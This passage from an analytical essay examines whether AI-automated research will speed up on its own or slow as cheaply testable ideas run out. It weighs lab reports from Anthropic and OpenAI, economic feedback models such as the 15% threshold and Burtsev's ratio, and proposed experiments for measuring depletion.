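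| Duplicated work | Falls, but not per distinct idea | Rises | Falls less, if someone checks for duplicates first |
| One component at its ceiling | Falls for that component | Steady | Also falls for that component |
| Shortage of data | Mostly steady | Steady | Falls in subjects that lack new data |
| Long training runs | Steady | Few long tests finish, even with more chips | Steady |
| Deliberate pause | Steady | Drops on a known date | Steady |

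When computing is scarce, the gain per test may rise because a laboratory runs only its most promising experiments. A deliberate pause, like OpenAI's in 2026, could also raise the gain per test afterwards if researchers kept thinking of ideas while they waited.

Duplicated work is easy to mistake for depletion because both lower the average gain per test. If 50 agents test the same data filter, 49 of the tests add nothing. A company can check for duplication by running half as many agents for a month. The gain per test should rise if duplication was the problem, but not if ideas had run out.

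When a component is at its ceiling, such as low-level code that already uses most of what a chip can do, no ideas for improving it are left, whether they take little compute to test or a lot. If only that component is at its ceiling, moving the same number of low-compute tests to another component would restore the gain per test. If the gain doesn't recover, the shortage of ideas is more general.

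If a shortage of data is causing the slowdown, progress should slow more in some subjects than in others. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that, after 2028, the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. Mathematics and coding, where reinforcement learning works well, depend less on that supply, so they should slow less. Small tests need little text, so they could keep showing gains that the largest runs no longer deliver.

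Long training runs limit progress even when chips are plentiful. Chan and colleagues note that training can take three months or more. Extra chips let a company run more long tests at once, but it still has to wait for one generation's results before designing the next.

Two causes not in the table look exactly like depletion in these records. Agents may lack the ability to find the remaining ideas, or their training may have taught them to propose only a few kinds. To rule these out, the company has to give the same code to different researchers. The NanoGPT speedrun in effect served as such a test, and people kept finding improvements that agents had missed.

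### The 15% threshold and the 9% estimate

Economists have tried to estimate how strong the feedback is now. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In their calculation, progress accelerates by itself if

r × (research productivity gained per point) × (points gained per unit of ln S) > 1

They set r at 1 because efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year. For the last term, they compare models' scores with the computing used to train them. Each unit of ln S, a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency, comes out at about 6.5 points, if better algorithms raise the score as much as the equivalent extra computing would. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. (The percentages here are differences in natural logarithms.)

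The 9% is an estimate of the actual value. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Studies from that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers any more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold increase in their output. If the true increase was from nothing to fourfold, the gain per point was

ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087

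or about 9%. To meet the threshold over the same 16 points, research would have had to become almost 12 times as productive.

The fourfold figure is probably too high. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports the same figure from a March 2026 poll, in which 130 research staff compared their output with and without AI. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower. The staff were also judging Mythos Preview, a different model from the one whose score is used in the calculation. And the poll asked about people's output, but research also depends on computing power for experiments.

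The threshold is no more certain. It would be 11% at the r of 1.39 that Chan and colleagues use, and the estimated 9% would be enough if r were about 1.8. In a note for METR, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise from 9%, since recent models have helped research much more than early ones did. But depletion lowers r, which raises the threshold. If better models bring the gain per point to 20% while depletion cuts r from 1 to 0.5, the threshold becomes 31%. That is above the gain, so progress slows even though each new model helps research more than the last. The two changes may well happen together, because better automated researchers use up cheaply testable ideas faster.

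The value of 1 for r may already be out of date. It rests on a 2024 estimate of efficiency growth, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If research input now grew tenfold a year and efficiency still tripled, the same method would give an r of 0.48 and a threshold of 32%. But the method assumes steady growth, so such a sudden change in research input would make its result unreliable.

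### What the laboratories report

Anthropic's best-known figure, 26% for August 2026, measures how much of its research and development AI "leads". Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company uses a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous). The 26% is the share at AL4, where AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

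Anthropic derived these figures from internal documents and messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that laboratories have no standard method for such measurements and that AI systems evaluate work produced by AI.

Even an accurate figure for AI's share of research would not show whether cheaply testable ideas are running out. In the worked model, AI does all the research from the first day, and those ideas still run out.

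OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it has reached its goal of an automated research intern, meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the work and set the research priorities. OpenAI's claim is about the difficulty of the tasks, so a system that fits this description could run thousands of tests correctly and still find very little.

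The speed of research is a more relevant measure. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) covers Anthropic's risk report for August 2026. The company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the research was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

This is compatible with a fourfold increase in staff output if extra labour has a limited effect on the pace of progress. At the median value in Davidson and Houlden's model, quadrupling labour makes progress only 1.5 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes ten times as much labour.

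Anthropic has made the stronger claim that doubling overall progress in this way would take roughly ten times the gain it observed, or about a 40-fold gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, guessing that progress would double if everyone worked about five times as fast and that a 40-fold speed-up would have a much larger effect. If the pace of progress rises as a power of labour, Anthropic's claim implies an exponent of about 0.19, and the fivefold guess implies 0.43. Both lie within Davidson and Houlden's range of 0.15 to 0.6, so the disagreement reflects real uncertainty about how much extra labour speeds up progress.

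METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says Anthropic's February 2026 risk report overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before full automation. It also cites METR's research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from the kind of survey used in the report.

With each release, Anthropic runs an internal test that asks the new model to speed up the training code of a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Every model starts from the original code, with none of the improvements that earlier models found, so the results show that newer models find more of the same stock of ideas, not whether that stock is running out. To measure depletion, each model would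 have to start from the best code so far.

### Fast progress and self-amplifying progress

Anthropic thinks progress is unlikely to stall, partly because every capability it can measure has so far stayed on trend. But in the worked model, the pace of progress keeps rising until researchers have used up 60% of the cheaply testable ideas, so the trend could hold even as those ideas run out.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, makes a more general argument that the speed of progress is a poor guide to the strength of the feedback. He considers a small improvement in AI's ability to do research. It makes later research more productive, by an amount a. Only a fraction χ of that benefit survives testing, training and deployment to reach the next generation of systems. Advancing also makes further progress harder, by an amount σ. Whether the improvement grows or fades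 over successive generations depends on

R_AI = χa/σ

A small lead grows if this ratio is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Under the Jones law with full automation, χa equals λ and σ equals β, so the ratio equals r.

Spending more on research doesn't change the ratio of feedback to growing difficulty, because it speeds up both in the same proportion. Suppose laboratory A advances ten times as fast as laboratory B because it spends far more, and that a new generation of systems takes half a year in both. The ratio is 0.8 in A and 1.2 in B. Each laboratory then gets a small, lucky gain in capability, which growing difficulty alone would erode at a rate of 2 per year in A and 0.2 per year in B. With feedback included, the gain shrinks by about a fifth each year in A, while in B it grows by less than 4% a year and takes about 19 years to double. Someone comparing only benchmark scores would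 think A had the stronger feedback, because A advances faster.

Feedback can speed up progress substantially without amplifying itself. In one of Burtsev's simulations, the ratio never reaches 1, but feedback still cuts the time to get 80% of the way to the limit from 96 years to 74. He chose the inputs to illustrate different patterns, so these times are not forecasts.

Slow training runs could also make strong feedback look weak, even when plenty of ideas are left, because they lengthen the delay between generations. With a ratio of 2, a lead can double at most once per generation, no matter how much research the company does.

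Measuring one company may not be enough to tell whether depletion caused its slowdown. Suppose each of two companies has a ratio of 0.7 from its own improvements and gains another 0.4 from the other's. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a ratio of 1.1. If one stopped publishing its methods, the other could slow down without having run out of ideas of its own.

The past speedup in AI capabilities is ambiguous in the same way. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A new stock of cheaply testable ideas could explain this even if the amount AI helps with research did not change.

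### Experiments and data that would help

Chan and colleagues use estimates of r from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who argue that researchers would now learn more from experiments than from further analysis of historical data. Ho and Whitfill propose measuring how much software progress comes from better data, giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing, and checking how well algorithms developed in small runs work in large ones.

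Randomised computing budgets could measure depletion directly, provided that the experiment compares total gains and not just speed. In the worked model, doubling the chips doubles the pace at any given value of S, however few ideas are left, but the total gain depends on how many are left. Suppose two teams start from the same code, share no results and run only cheap tests, which need a fixed amount of computing each. One team raises ln S by 0.5. With ten times as much computing, the other would raise it by about 3.3 if the stock of cheaply testable ideas is 5, and by about 4.8 if it is 50. The size of the stock can therefore be estimated from how far the second team's gain falls short of ten times the first team's. Both teams should have the same number of researchers, so that duplicated work doesn't cause the shortfall.

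Testing small-run results at larger scales would instead measure how many ideas can be tested cheaply in the first place. Ho and Whitfill point out that checking whether an algorithm works at the frontier takes a frontier training run, which few organisations can afford.

Both the economists and Chan and colleagues also ask companies to share data they already have or could collect. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report this data in a standard form to officials and outside auditors, because voluntary reports are incomplete and uneven.

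| Data | Who asks | Would it show depletion? |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency, and spending on staff, experiments and running AI researchers | Both | Only as a lower overall r, whatever the cause |
| Share of advances that AI produces | Both | No |
| Spending on experiments by research area over time | Cunningham and colleagues | Indirectly, through a shift to areas with expensive tests |
| Efficiency gains measured at several scales | Cunningham and colleagues | No, but it would help to size the cheap stock |
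| Managers' estimates of progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both | Cunningham and colleagues | No, but it would help to identify a shortage of computing |
| Returns to spending on agents, people and mixed teams in real training problems | Cunningham and colleagues | Yes, if repeated as the code improves |

None of these requests covers the most direct evidence, which is a record of each test's date, the component tested, the computing used and the gain after re-testing. A company could group the tests by how much computing they used and publish each group's monthly average gain without revealing any of the ideas. If the average fell for tests that used little computing but held steady for those that used a lot, that would be hard to explain except by depletion or a change in the researchers.

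To rule out a change in the researchers, the company could give one unchanged agent the same number of tests on versions of the code from different dates. If the agent improves the newer versions less, the ideas within its reach have become rarer. The agent must have no prior knowledge of the later improvements. Such knowledge spoiled METR's first attempt to start agents from an old speedrun record. The company could avoid this problem by using private code that it has kept out of the agent's training data.
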